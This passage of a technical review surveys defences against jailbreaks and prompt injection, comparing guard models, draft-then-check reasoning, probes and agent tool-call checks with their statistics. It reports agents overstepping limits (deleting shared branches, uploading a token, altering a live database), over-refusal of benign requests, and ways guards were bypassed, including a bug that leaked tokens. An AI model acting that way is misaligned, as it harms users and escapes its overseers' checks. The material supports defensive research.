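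| Defence | Harmful compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 / 68.7 | 6.4 / 5.6 | 61.9 / 78.0 |
| Guard model checks the finished reply | 21.9 / 24.2 | 6.4 / 5.6 | 61.6 / 77.7 |
| Fine-tuning on direct replies | 28.3 / 35.1 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 54.5 / 72.1 |
| Answer-Then-Check, fine-tuning | 9.5 / 10.5 | 2.8 / 3.6 | 59.8 / 75.5 |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 0.7 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 57.6 / 76.1 |

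Over-refusal fell along with harmful compliance, which is unusual among the methods covered so far. The fine-tuned models were still weak against PAIR, an attack that revises the request after each failure. They complied about 30% of the time, compared with less than 4% after reinforcement learning.

Llama Guard, which judged these replies, had also filtered the training data and supplied the safety reward. A different classifier gave lower rates of harmful compliance but ranked the defences in the table in much the same order, so the overall result doesn't seem to depend on which classifier is used.

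The second row shows that the guard model let many harmful replies through even though it had the whole reply to judge, probably because it was also given the disguised request, which could mislead it. When Llama Guard acted as the final judge, the researchers gave it the plain version of the request instead.

### How much the draft adds

Cao and colleagues also trained a model to analyse only the request, using the same roughly 80,000 requests and the same model to write the analyses. They call this their version of deliberative alignment, though it lacks OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage. This experiment provides the fairest available comparison between judging a request and judging a draft.

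Across two kinds of jailbreak, the Llama model without this training complied 50% of the time. Training it to analyze the request first cut that to 10.0%, and training it to analyze a draft answer cut it to 6.7%. Over-refusal on XSTest was 2.8% for both trained versions. Most of the benefit came from training the model to write either analysis, and using a draft lowered compliance by only about 3 more percentage points. With 313 requests per jailbreak, that difference was 16 replies on one and 4 on the other. Neither jailbreak splits the harmful aim into fragments, as Fu and colleagues did, and a draft ought to help most against attacks that do.

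A second comparison is more favourable to the format. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 63,000 Answer-Then-Check examples taken only from WildJailbreak, and compared it with the same model trained on direct replies to all 262,000 WildJailbreak requests. Average harmful compliance was 24.5% with the drafts and 35.1% without. On TAP, a kind of jailbreak missing from both training sets, it was 25.6% with the drafts and 59.4% without. But different models wrote the replies in the two sets, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Adding examples of three more kinds of jailbreak lowered the average to 10.5%, but the tests also include those three kinds.

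The reinforcement learning results are harder to attribute to the draft. The reward favours safe summaries, so the trained model's summaries of its planned answers are almost always safe. If the model plans a harmless answer to a harmful request, it must have reacted to the harm before its written check began. The best version of Answer-Then-Check therefore rarely drafts a harmful answer and catches it, and may work more like a model that judges the request.

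Smaller training sets can teach the format. Cao and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-7B on 500 examples made it about as robust as training it on the full set, though they compared the two on fewer tests. They also included 524 examples about self-harm in which the model offers support instead of only refusing. Two judge models rated the resulting replies better than those of a system with a guard model in 70% to 83% of comparisons.

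### A verdict after every reasoning step

Answer-Then-Check makes one judgement, after the summary is complete. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge each step of its reasoning as it goes. After every step, the model writes one of three tokens, SAFE, UNSAFE or RETHINK. RETHINK means the reasoning may be heading somewhere harmful and needs care. The model also labels its final answer, so software can hide anything marked UNSAFE from the user.

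A 70B distilled version of R1 wrote the training traces for about 52,000 ordinary instructions and 520 harmful requests. It labelled its own steps as it wrote, and most of the resulting tokens were RETHINK. Llama Guard then relabelled the steps to make the tokens more accurate.

The trained model learns to imitate these traces, and a *contrastive loss* gives it extra practice at choosing the right token. Let p⁺ be the probability of the correct token after a step and p⁻ the probability of its opposite. The loss is

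−log σ(log p⁺ − log p⁻) = −log [p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)],

where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the correct token has a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.2, the loss is 0.29. If the two are the other way round, it is 1.39. Training lowers the loss by moving the two probabilities apart. The fraction in brackets is the same two-way comparison that In and colleagues used to test whether reasoning models could recognise harmful requests.

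Average harmful compliance fell from 61% to 5% across six open models and three kinds of jailbreak. Erase-and-Check, a defence that runs an early guard model on the user's prompt, reduced it to 22%. Zhu and colleagues removed the contrastive loss, and then the tokens as well, to find out which parts of the training mattered. The table averages their results over the three kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Reasoning only (%) | Reasoning and tokens (%) | With contrastive loss (%) |
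|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 74.0 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.0 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.3 | 44.3 | 31.3 | 13.7 |

For the Llama and Qwen models, most of the improvement comes from learning to reason about safety. The tokens and the contrastive loss matter much more for Vicuna, an older model. After the full training, Vicuna still complied with 37% of the requests in one kind of jailbreak.

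The published failures are mainly errors of judgement. In one, the model wrote that its text was for educational purposes, labelled it SAFE and went on to describe an attack on cash machines. In another, a user asked how to "strangle options" to make money. A strangle is an ordinary trading strategy, but the model treated the request as possibly illegal, marked that step UNSAFE and refused. Over-refusal rose in the Llama and Vicuna models in Zhu and colleagues' own XSTest results, although they conclude that their method does not cause it.

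### What writing a draft costs

Drafting an answer before judging it can make the output longer. On mathematics problems, Answer-Then-Check increased the average output length from 834 to 1,124 tokens for Llama and from 550 to 911 for Qwen. On harmful requests the output became shorter, because the original models often wrote long harmful answers. AltTrain's one-sentence assessment of the request is much shorter than a draft and a check.

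To save time on ordinary questions, Cao and colleagues added 1,000 examples with direct replies, which taught the model to skip the draft when it seemed unnecessary. Qwen's average output on mathematics fell to 600 tokens. The rate of compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, from 3.7% to 5.0% for Llama and from 5.9% to 6.8% for Qwen on a smaller set of tests. To skip the draft, the model must judge the request without writing its reasoning down, so this version is again vulnerable to harmful requests that look harmless.

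The second drawback is that the hidden part of the output can contain harmful text even when the reply is a refusal. On a scale where 1 is completely safe, the fine-tuned Llama model's summaries averaged 0.79 overall and only 0.62 for plain harmful requests, although it refused nearly all of those. A company that runs the model can filter out the summary, but if the model's parameters are public, anyone running it can read everything it writes. Reinforcement learning solves this problem by making harmful drafts rare, and it raised the average to 0.995.

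A summary may also fail to match the answer that follows. In the training data, each summary condensed an existing answer, so the two were likely to agree. In use, the model writes the summary first, and nothing forces the answer to follow it. A summary of a few sentences can also leave out the details that make an answer dangerous.

Cao and colleagues' results put a rough limit on how many unsafe replies this problem can explain. On four groups of tests, the fine-tuned Llama model gave an unsafe reply 3.7% of the time, and its analysis judged a harmful summary safe 2.4% of the time. Even if every such summary led to an unsafe reply, about a third of the unsafe replies must have another cause. Some probably followed a harmless summary, and others may have followed a harmful one that the analysis correctly flagged. The judge also mislabelled a few plain refusals as unsafe.

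The fixed template is another weakness because an attacker who knows it can try to interfere with the summary. In a test of this attack, average harmful compliance rose from 3.7% to about 7%.

### Judging replies only during training

A model can avoid these drawbacks by judging drafts only during training and answering directly afterwards. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *SDGO* after finding that models were much better at recognising harmful requests than at responding to them safely. They gave seven models 500 disguised harmful requests, once to answer and once to judge as harmful or not. Qwen2.5-72B identified all of them as harmful but gave safe replies to only 21%. The test had no harmless requests in the same disguise, so a model that called everything in that style harmful would also have scored 100%.

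SDGO uses the model's own judgement as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply, then judges both the request and the reply:

| | Reply judged safe | Reply judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Request judged harmful | +1 | −1 |
| Request judged harmless | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The model also judges whether a safe reply is appropriate, and the reward changes sign if it isn't. Refusing to answer a harmless question without good reason therefore gets a reward of −0.5.

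For each request, the model writes eight replies, and training compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model judges a request harmful, and six of its eight replies are harmful while two are proper refusals. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each refusal has an advantage of about 1.73 and each harmful reply about −0.58, so training makes refusals more likely. The researchers repeated the training three times, each time with 2,000 new examples and replies from the latest version of the model.

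The *safety gap* is the share of harmful requests on which the model's judgement and reply disagree, including cases where it calls a request harmless but gives a safe reply. Training reduced the gap from 36% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68% to 1% for Qwen2.5-7B. A small gap alone doesn't show that a model is safe, because calling a harmful request harmless and then fulfilling it doesn't add to the gap. But harmful compliance, as judged by GPT-4o, also fell, from 34% to 0% for Llama and from 81% to 0% for Qwen.

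Those tests used the same four kinds of jailbreak as the training. On a separate set with new requests or new kinds of jailbreak, harmful compliance fell from 28% to 0% for Llama and from 51% to 3% for Qwen. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 6% to 10% for Llama and from 2% to 6% for Qwen. Fine-tuning on Claude's replies raised it more, to 12% and 17%.

Ding and colleagues argue that SDGO links the two abilities, so that better judgement now produces safer replies. When they trained the SDGO-trained Qwen model further on judging harmful requests, its harmful compliance on the separate set fell from 3% to 0%. The same extra training lowered the untreated model's rate only from 51% to 46%. But the drop from 3% to 0% was just eight replies out of 300, and all the extra examples were harmful, so the model may have become more inclined to refuse.

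If the model mistakes a harmful reply for a safe one, training that relies on its judgement can reward that reply and make similar ones more likely. The trained model also writes no verdict when it answers. Developers can ask for one in a separate prompt, as Ding and colleagues did to measure the gap, but the model may not make the same judgement when it answers normally.

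## Leaving the assessment to a separate model or a separate call

SDGO uses a separate judgement only during training. Other systems run a separate judge, usually a guard model, while the answering model is in use. An input guard reads the request and can block it before the answering model starts. An output guard reads the reply once it is finished or while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers include both an input guard and an output guard.

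### Training a guard from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper is mainly concerned with *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a field. An attack that works on only one question is less dangerous, because someone without expertise would need help with many steps of a weapons project.

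The training data comes from a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include high-school chemistry and common medicines. A model without safety training writes requests and replies on each topic. The researchers then translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and add ordinary harmless conversations to limit false alarms.

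The input guard is a language model fine-tuned to label the whole prompt. The output guard gives a score z after every token of the reply, which estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. By the end of training, its prediction at token t is the highest probability so far:

pₜ = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ)).

Developers' software stops a reply once the guard's score passes a threshold, and a lower score later can't undo that. In a test on 10,000 replies to attacks, the guards blocked 96.7%. In 1.2% of the attacks, the output guard stopped the reply only after harmful content had appeared.

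Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. Nobody submitted an attack that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller guards for chemical weapons only. The guards cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. They raised the refusal rate in 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. These figures are much better for everyday use than the prototype's, but the bounty participants had attacked only the prototype.

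False alarms were much more common on expert material. The guards flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in the harder GPQA. Larger guards made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

### Reading the reply together with the request

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that judging the request and the reply separately can miss harmful replies, because some look harmless unless the guard also knows what the user asked. Their *exchange classifier* reads the request and the reply together while the model is still writing the reply.

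It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheap first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive guard. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share q reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂.

The first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second model's compute, c₂, is set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The final version replaces the first model with a probe on the answering model's activations, which adds almost no compute because the answering model produces those activations anyway. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

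The table compares the four designs. A high-risk jailbreak here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals of real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
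| Cheap guard, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The saving in compute is clear, but there were too few jailbreaks to rank the three newer designs. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.8 high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could easily be chance. Together, the newer designs had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

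Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their table lists 0.073% for the older design, so most of the improvement did not come from the new architecture.

The probe computes z = w · h + b at each token, where h contains activations from every layer. Its training labels describe whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore weight each token's error in proportion to exp(z/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. The tokens that look most harmful dominate the training, and the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is

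0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score.

Combining the probe and the guard worked better than using either alone, and the probe's scores correlated less with the guard's than two guards' scores did with each other. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model's activations can indicate harm even when the model complies. Because the probe reads the answering model's activations, the best version is only partly separate from that model, and a new answering model would need a new probe.

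### What a separate judge gains and loses

Code can enforce a guard's verdict whatever the answering model writes, but only if the code works. One apparent universal jailbreak in Anthropic's 2025 test exploited a bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged the reply.

Developers can also give a guard a narrow definition of harm and retrain it when a new attack appears, without changing the answering model. Sharma and colleagues found that guards worked best when they started from a model without safety training, probably because safety training brings in broader ideas of harm.

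A separate judge has its own context and isn't trying to complete the user's request, so it is less prone to continue in whatever direction a text has taken, a tendency that Lyu and colleagues describe. Its independence is limited because it still reads text that an attacker wrote.

The main disadvantage is that a guard can usually only block or allow, so it can't help with the harmless part of a request. It may also have less knowledge of the subject than the model it protects, and an input guard can delay the reply. Two hybrid designs are meant to recover some of the lost flexibility by using the guard's verdict to change how the answering model replies.

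### Giving the guard's report to the answering model

In the design of Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, an outside defender reads the request first. If it judges the request clearly unsafe, the software sends a refusal. Otherwise, the software puts the defender's report R in front of the request x, and the answering model M writes

y = M(R, x).

The report takes the place of an assessment that the model writes itself, and the reply can depart from it in the same way.

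The lightweight version uses a small guard model, Qwen3Guard, which labels the request safe, controversial or unsafe in one pass. The software blocks unsafe requests and attaches a short report to the rest. The more thorough version uses an agent that can extract names and relationships, search for suspicious patterns and run other classifiers before recommending whether to block, flag or allow the request. The agent also writes a longer report.

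The table shows results for the reasoning model Qwen3-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of jailbreak. Each cell gives results on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench first and GPTFuzz second. An independent model scored harmfulness from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full help).

| Defender | Replies without a refusal (%) | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | Average report length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
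| None | 88.6 / 80.4 | 2.25 / 2.30 | none |
| Qwen3Guard, one pass | 54.4 / 48.2 | 1.44 / 1.37 | 28 / 28 |
| Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.6 / 19.4 | 1.10 / 1.08 | 284 / 322 |
| Agent using gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 / 19.2 | 1.04 / 1.04 | 187 / 185 |

Xu and colleagues call the first measure the attack success rate, but it counts any reply without a recognised refusal phrase as a success. For one kind of jailbreak, 82% of the undefended replies counted as successes even though their average harmfulness score was 1.00. The agents also do better on the harmfulness scores, which are more informative.

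These results don't show how much the reports help, because the averages include requests that the defender blocked. A fair test would compare the full system with a version in which the defender blocks the same requests but passes on the others without a report. The tests also contain only attacks, so they don't measure over-refusal.

The researchers also tested whether the defence narrows the difference between a model's reasoning trace and its final reply, since a trace can look more cautious than the reply that follows. Only one of their 24 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance. Each comparison used only five kinds of attack, so even a real effect would have been hard to detect.

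### Allow, warn, review or refuse

The other hybrid gives the guard more than two verdicts. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of someone who asks where the elevator is and attaches a photo of a burning building. Directions to the elevator could be dangerous, but a refusal doesn't help the person escape. The paper's guard, JudiAct, can choose *allow*, *refuse*, *warn* or *review*. *Warn* allows limited help with a warning, and *review* is for cases where an important fact is missing, such as whether a fire extinguisher suits the fire.

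JudiAct is a guard model that writes its own assessment before giving a verdict. It first writes three short notes on the facts, the condition that affects whether help is safe, and the relevant rule. It then compares the notes with the original input and chooses an action. JudiAct is a vision-language model with four billion parameters, trained on 20,126 labelled requests and replies.

On a separate test set, the trained model's F1, averaged over the four actions, was 75.3% for requests and 71.2% for replies, compared with 43.8% and 42.5% for the untrained version. The trained model scored lowest on *review*, at 61.3% for requests and 46.3% for replies. Two annotators initially chose the same action 85.5% of the time, so some cases were difficult for people too.

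He and colleagues then compared guarding before and after generation, using the same answering model each time. Before generation, a *warn* verdict instructs the answering model to give limited help and explain the risks. After generation, a *warn* verdict triggers one revision of the draft. *Review* and *refuse* each return a fixed message. Guards with only two verdicts either allow or refuse.

The table shows average scores, where higher is better. "Risk" covers five tests of harmful requests, and "help" covers four tests that also reward useful answers or correct handling of context.

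| Guard | Before generation: risk / help (%) | After generation: risk / help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 / 67.2 | 76.5 / 67.2 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 92.7 / 47.8 | 90.1 / 61.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.8 / 68.7 | 80.1 / 68.1 |
| JudiAct | 86.2 / 69.8 | 86.0 / 68.8 |

Placement mattered most for GuardReasoner-Omni, the strictest guard. When it checked drafts instead of requests, it reduced helpfulness far less and did only 2.6 points worse on risk, probably because many requests that looked dangerous had led to harmless replies. JudiAct did about equally well in both positions, so its extra verdicts seem to matter more than its placement.

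JudiAct still let many harmful requests through. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, it cut compliance from 40.8% to 25.3% when the check ran before generation and to 29.6% when it ran after. Each check took a median of 4.47 seconds on one graphics processor, which is a long wait before a chatbot starts to answer. The researchers trained only one model, with one random seed, and didn't test whether users could get help by answering a *review* message.

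The *warn* instruction is the same for every request, so it doesn't give the answering model the guard's reason for the warning. Xu and colleagues' design passes on the reason but has a coarser set of actions. Combining the two designs would be a natural next step.

### Predicting a refusal in another conversation

A developer could also ask the answering model for a verdict in a separate call. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) provides evidence on how well such a verdict matches the model's behaviour. The study used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation with no record of the prediction.

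The table groups requests by how often the model refused their different wordings. It shows the percentage of predictions that were correct.

| Model | All requests | Consistently answered | Usually answered | Usually refused | Consistently refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 66.0 | 69.1 | 95.8 |
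| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 98.9 |

The scores in the middle columns are worse than they look. Each request had three wordings, so a model that "usually" refuses has refused two of the three, and always guessing the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 barely beat that baseline, Llama did no better than it, and the Claude models beat it by about 8 to 12 points. Three trials also can't produce a 50% refusal rate, which undermines Gondil's claim that models are rarely evenly split.

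Llama failed mostly by predicting refusals that didn't happen. To separate this bias from the ability to tell requests apart, Gondil calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of refusals the model predicted, F is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal, and z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. Llama's d′ was 3.29, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 3.25. It could distinguish the two groups about as well, but it set its threshold for predicting a refusal too low.

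Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that did not happen and missed only 3 that did. Its error rate was 20.7% on "likely harmful" requests and 9.0% on "borderline" ones, perhaps because the models nearly always answered the borderline ones. Confidence ratings were useful for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was right 98.3% of the time when it gave its highest rating. But GPT-5.2 also gave its highest rating to 80% of the predictions it got wrong.

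Accuracy depends heavily on how refusal is defined. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, because the model often refuses part of a request and helps with the rest, which a yes-or-no prediction doesn't capture well.

In this experiment, the prediction could not influence the reply, so any agreement must come from what the model learned in training and from the request itself. Agreement was still above 95% on requests that most of the models consistently refused. High agreement between a verdict and a reply in the same output is therefore weak evidence that the verdict caused the reply. Borderline requests are a better test for an effect, because the separate judgement and the reply often disagree on them.

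As with SDGO's safety gap, agreement between a model's prediction and its behaviour doesn't by itself show good judgement, because a model that predicts it will help with something harmful and then does so gets a perfect score.

### One borderline request under three designs

Xu and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with an "educational framework" to teach students about identity theft, including the methods criminals use. They treat the message as a disguised request for instructions, but a real teacher could write the same thing.

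A guard that can only block or allow has no good option for this request. The agent using gpt-oss-20b recommended blocking it, so a teacher would have received nothing. Qwen3Guard labelled it safe, and the answering model praised the framework and offered to develop it.

With the hybrid, the agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged the request as suspicious and explained that the details could be misused. After reading this report, the answering model focused on how to prevent and detect identity theft, which would suit a lesson.

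The researchers did not test an assessment written by the answering model itself. A model trained with deliberative alignment could reach a similar result by reasoning that its policy allows education but forbids instructions. This wouldn't require a second model, but the educational wording could mislead the answering model as it misled Qwen3Guard.

As an invented example, suppose 100 such requests arrive and each design recognises the danger in 90. The answering model reveals usable criminal methods half the time without a warning and 5% of the time with one. When warned, it otherwise gives safe, useful help.

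| Design | Refusals | Harmful replies | Safe, useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard that blocks | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Hybrid or in-generation assessment | 0 | 9.5 | 90.5 |

The hybrid and the in-generation assessment could do somewhat worse than this if a mistaken "safe" verdict makes the model more likely to comply. At the two-thirds rate Ma and colleagues saw after a mistaken COMPLY, the 9.5 harmful replies would become about 11.

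In the table, blocking prevents 4.5 harmful replies and loses 85.5 useful ones. Blocking is the better choice only if one harmful reply is more than 19 times as bad as losing one useful reply. That ratio is easy to justify for instructions on making a chemical weapon, but much harder to justify for a lesson on identity theft.

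## Safety checks before an agent's tool calls

An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a command line or an email account, reads the result and decides what to do next. An agent's actions can do harm that a later refusal can't undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which the company's models deleted shared code, uploaded an engineer's access token and tried to alter a live database. Each time, the model was trying to help and went further than the user intended.

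A model that refuses unsafe requests well in chat may still act unsafely when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models on 2,304 prompts and found that they often refused a request in text but made the unsafe tool call when given tools. In the worst case, this happened with 66% of the requests refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also found only a partial link between written refusals and tool calls, and the strength of that link varied by model. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models that handle images as well as text, failures to refuse rose by up to 68.7% in relative terms when the models could use tools.

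*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the structured format in which developers describe tools to a model. This format weakens the internal signals associated with refusal. The paper's remedy, SafeKeep, describes the tools in plain text and asks the model for a yes-or-no verdict on the request before the agent starts.

### A harmless request with a harmful third step

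A single safety assessment at the start can't catch harm that only becomes apparent later. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a piece of code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those matching a pattern and tried to delete them. The table adds some invented details and a check before each action.

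| Stage | Proposed action | Safety assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | Tidying old branches is routine | The agent starts work |
| Action 1 | List all branches | Reading the list changes nothing | The agent finds 90 branches |
| Action 2 | Find branches unchanged for three months | Reading the dates changes nothing | The agent finds 40, six of them with a colleague's unfinished work |
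| Action 3 | Delete all 40 from the shared server | This could destroy a colleague's work, and the user may have meant only local copies | The check stops the deletion |
| Action 4 | Ask the user which branches to delete | Asking changes nothing | The agent waits |

The first assessment was reasonable because the request didn't mention the server or the colleague. A check on the agent's final message would have come after the deletion.

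### How MOSAIC decides when to check

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents to write such checks themselves. Their method, MOSAIC, divides each turn into three parts:

1. **Plan.** The model writes what it intends to do next.
2. **Check, if needed.** The model can write a safety assessment of the plan. It considers harmful intent, sensitive data, changes to permissions, irreversible effects and risks in the latest tool output.
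3. **Act.** The model calls a tool, gives its final answer or calls a refusal tool, which ends the task and records the reason.

The researchers describe the model's choice of whether to write a check as a learned gate, but it isn't a separate component. The gate is open if the model writes the marker that begins a check, and closed if it goes straight to the action. The model writes the exact tool call after the check, so the call can differ from the plan the model assessed.

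Nobody labels the individual steps in training. The model attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o compares every pair of *trajectories*, the full records of these attempts. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, so each attempt earns between 0 and 3 points. The total reward is

R = comparison points + format points − length penalty.

Correct formatting earns up to 2 points. A turn of L tokens loses max(0, (L − 400)/400) points, so a 600-token turn loses half a point.

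Comparing whole trajectories helps when two attempts end the same way. One agent might refuse a planted instruction immediately, while another follows it for several steps and then refuses. A judge that scores each attempt separately could give both the same mark, but one that compares them directly should rank the early refusal higher.

The judge makes mistakes, though. In one published example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The attempt that found and read a relevant file earned 2.5 points. A refusal earned 2, while two harmless general answers earned only 1 and 0.5. Rewards like these could teach the model to refuse too often. This judge also reads the model's written reasoning, unlike the one OpenAI uses in reinforcement learning.

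### What the training changed

Agarwal and colleagues trained three small open models on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 tasks, and tested them on other benchmarks. AgentHarm pairs harmful tasks with similar benign ones, and its harm score measures how much of a harmful task the agent carries out. Agent Security Bench tests *prompt injection*, in which someone plants an instruction that diverts the agent from its task. The instruction can be in the user's message (direct injection) or in a tool's output (indirect injection).

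Each cell gives the result before and after training. The first three results columns come from AgentHarm and the last three from Agent Security Bench.

| Model | Harm score (0 to 1) | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Benign tasks refused (%) | Direct injections that worked (%) | Indirect injections that worked (%) | Benign tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 / 0.09 | 74 / 87 | 13 / 15 | 55 / 42 | 40 / 33 | 90 / 84 |
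| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 / 0.08 | 86 / 89 | 13 / 23 | 46 / 29 | 46 / 43 | 44 / 85 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 94 / 88 | 43 / 19 | 19 / 28 | 28 / 39 | 78 / 91 |

Qwen2.5 became safer but slightly less useful, while Qwen3 mainly became better at finishing tasks. Phi-4 did worse on all four safety measures in the table but refused far fewer benign tasks. The researchers say that MOSAIC corrects each model's main weakness, but Phi-4's results look more like the effect of a lower threshold for acting.

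The written check can't explain Qwen3's improvement, because the trained model wrote one on only 0.1% of its AgentHarm turns. Qwen2.5 wrote one on 72% and Phi-4 on 30.5%. Qwen3 changed mostly by reasoning less, and its average benign turn shrank from 1,172 tokens to 262, while Qwen2.5's grew from 124 to 182. The researchers report that checks take up less than 20% of all tokens, but on harmful tasks they made up 45% of Phi-4's tokens (81 of 180 per turn).

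### Training without the check

To isolate the check's effect, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with a plan and a refusal tool but no separate check.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained without the check | Trained with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused (%) | 74 | 59 | 87 |
| Harm score, all harmful tasks | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Harm score, tasks not refused | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
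| Score on benign tasks not refused | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Direct injections that worked (%) | 55 | 49 | 42 |
| Indirect injections that worked (%) | 40 | 24 | 33 |

Without the check, the model refused far fewer harmful tasks, but its overall harm score was only slightly higher because it completed less of the tasks it attempted. This is probably partly because the model was less capable without the check, since it also did worse on benign tasks. Indirect injections succeeded less often without the check, which contradicts the paper's text. The check seems to help the model refuse openly harmful tasks, but the evidence on injections is mixed.

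The version without a check could still reason about safety in its plan. In one example, the plan included reasoning about whether raising the price of bread would be unethical. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a separate, labelled check more than the effect of safety reasoning in general.

When the judge scored each attempt separately instead of comparing attempts, refusals of harmful tasks fell from 87% to 79%, and successful indirect injections rose from 33% to 44%.

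### ToolSafe's separate guard

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate guard model, as many chat systems do, but runs it before every tool call. The guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps, the proposed call and the tool descriptions. It writes a short analysis and then judges whether the request is malicious, whether an outside attack caused the action, and how harmful the call is (0, 0.5 or 1). In training, each wrong judgement lowers the reward by a third of its maximum.

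When the guard flags a tool call, the agent receives the guard's analysis instead of the tool's output, with a suggestion to try something safer. In one example, an agent was updating a treatment plan when a tool's output contained an instruction to share another patient's cancer diagnosis. The agent proposed doing so, and the guard flagged this as unrelated to the request. The agent then went back to the treatment plan.

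On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in everyday tasks, the guard's advice cut the success rate of injections against a GPT-4o agent from 56.2% to 1.2%. The agent also completed 42.8% of the users' tasks, up from 26.9%. When the guard stopped the agent instead, 1.0% of injections succeeded, but the agent completed only 20.8% of the tasks.

Feedback protected the agent much better when it included reasons. For an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B, 86.5% of indirect injections in Agent Security Bench succeeded without a guard. This fell to 26.0% when the agent saw only the harmfulness rating and to 7.0% when it saw the full analysis. Part of the protection therefore depends on how the agent responds, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take the feedback into account.

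A check took 1.36 seconds on average. On AgentDojo, the guard lengthened the GPT-4o agent's context by 36%, but the agent needed fewer steps (3.8 instead of 6.4), probably because it no longer spent time on planted tasks.

Both papers tested GPT-4o on AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench. Each cell gives the result without and with the method.

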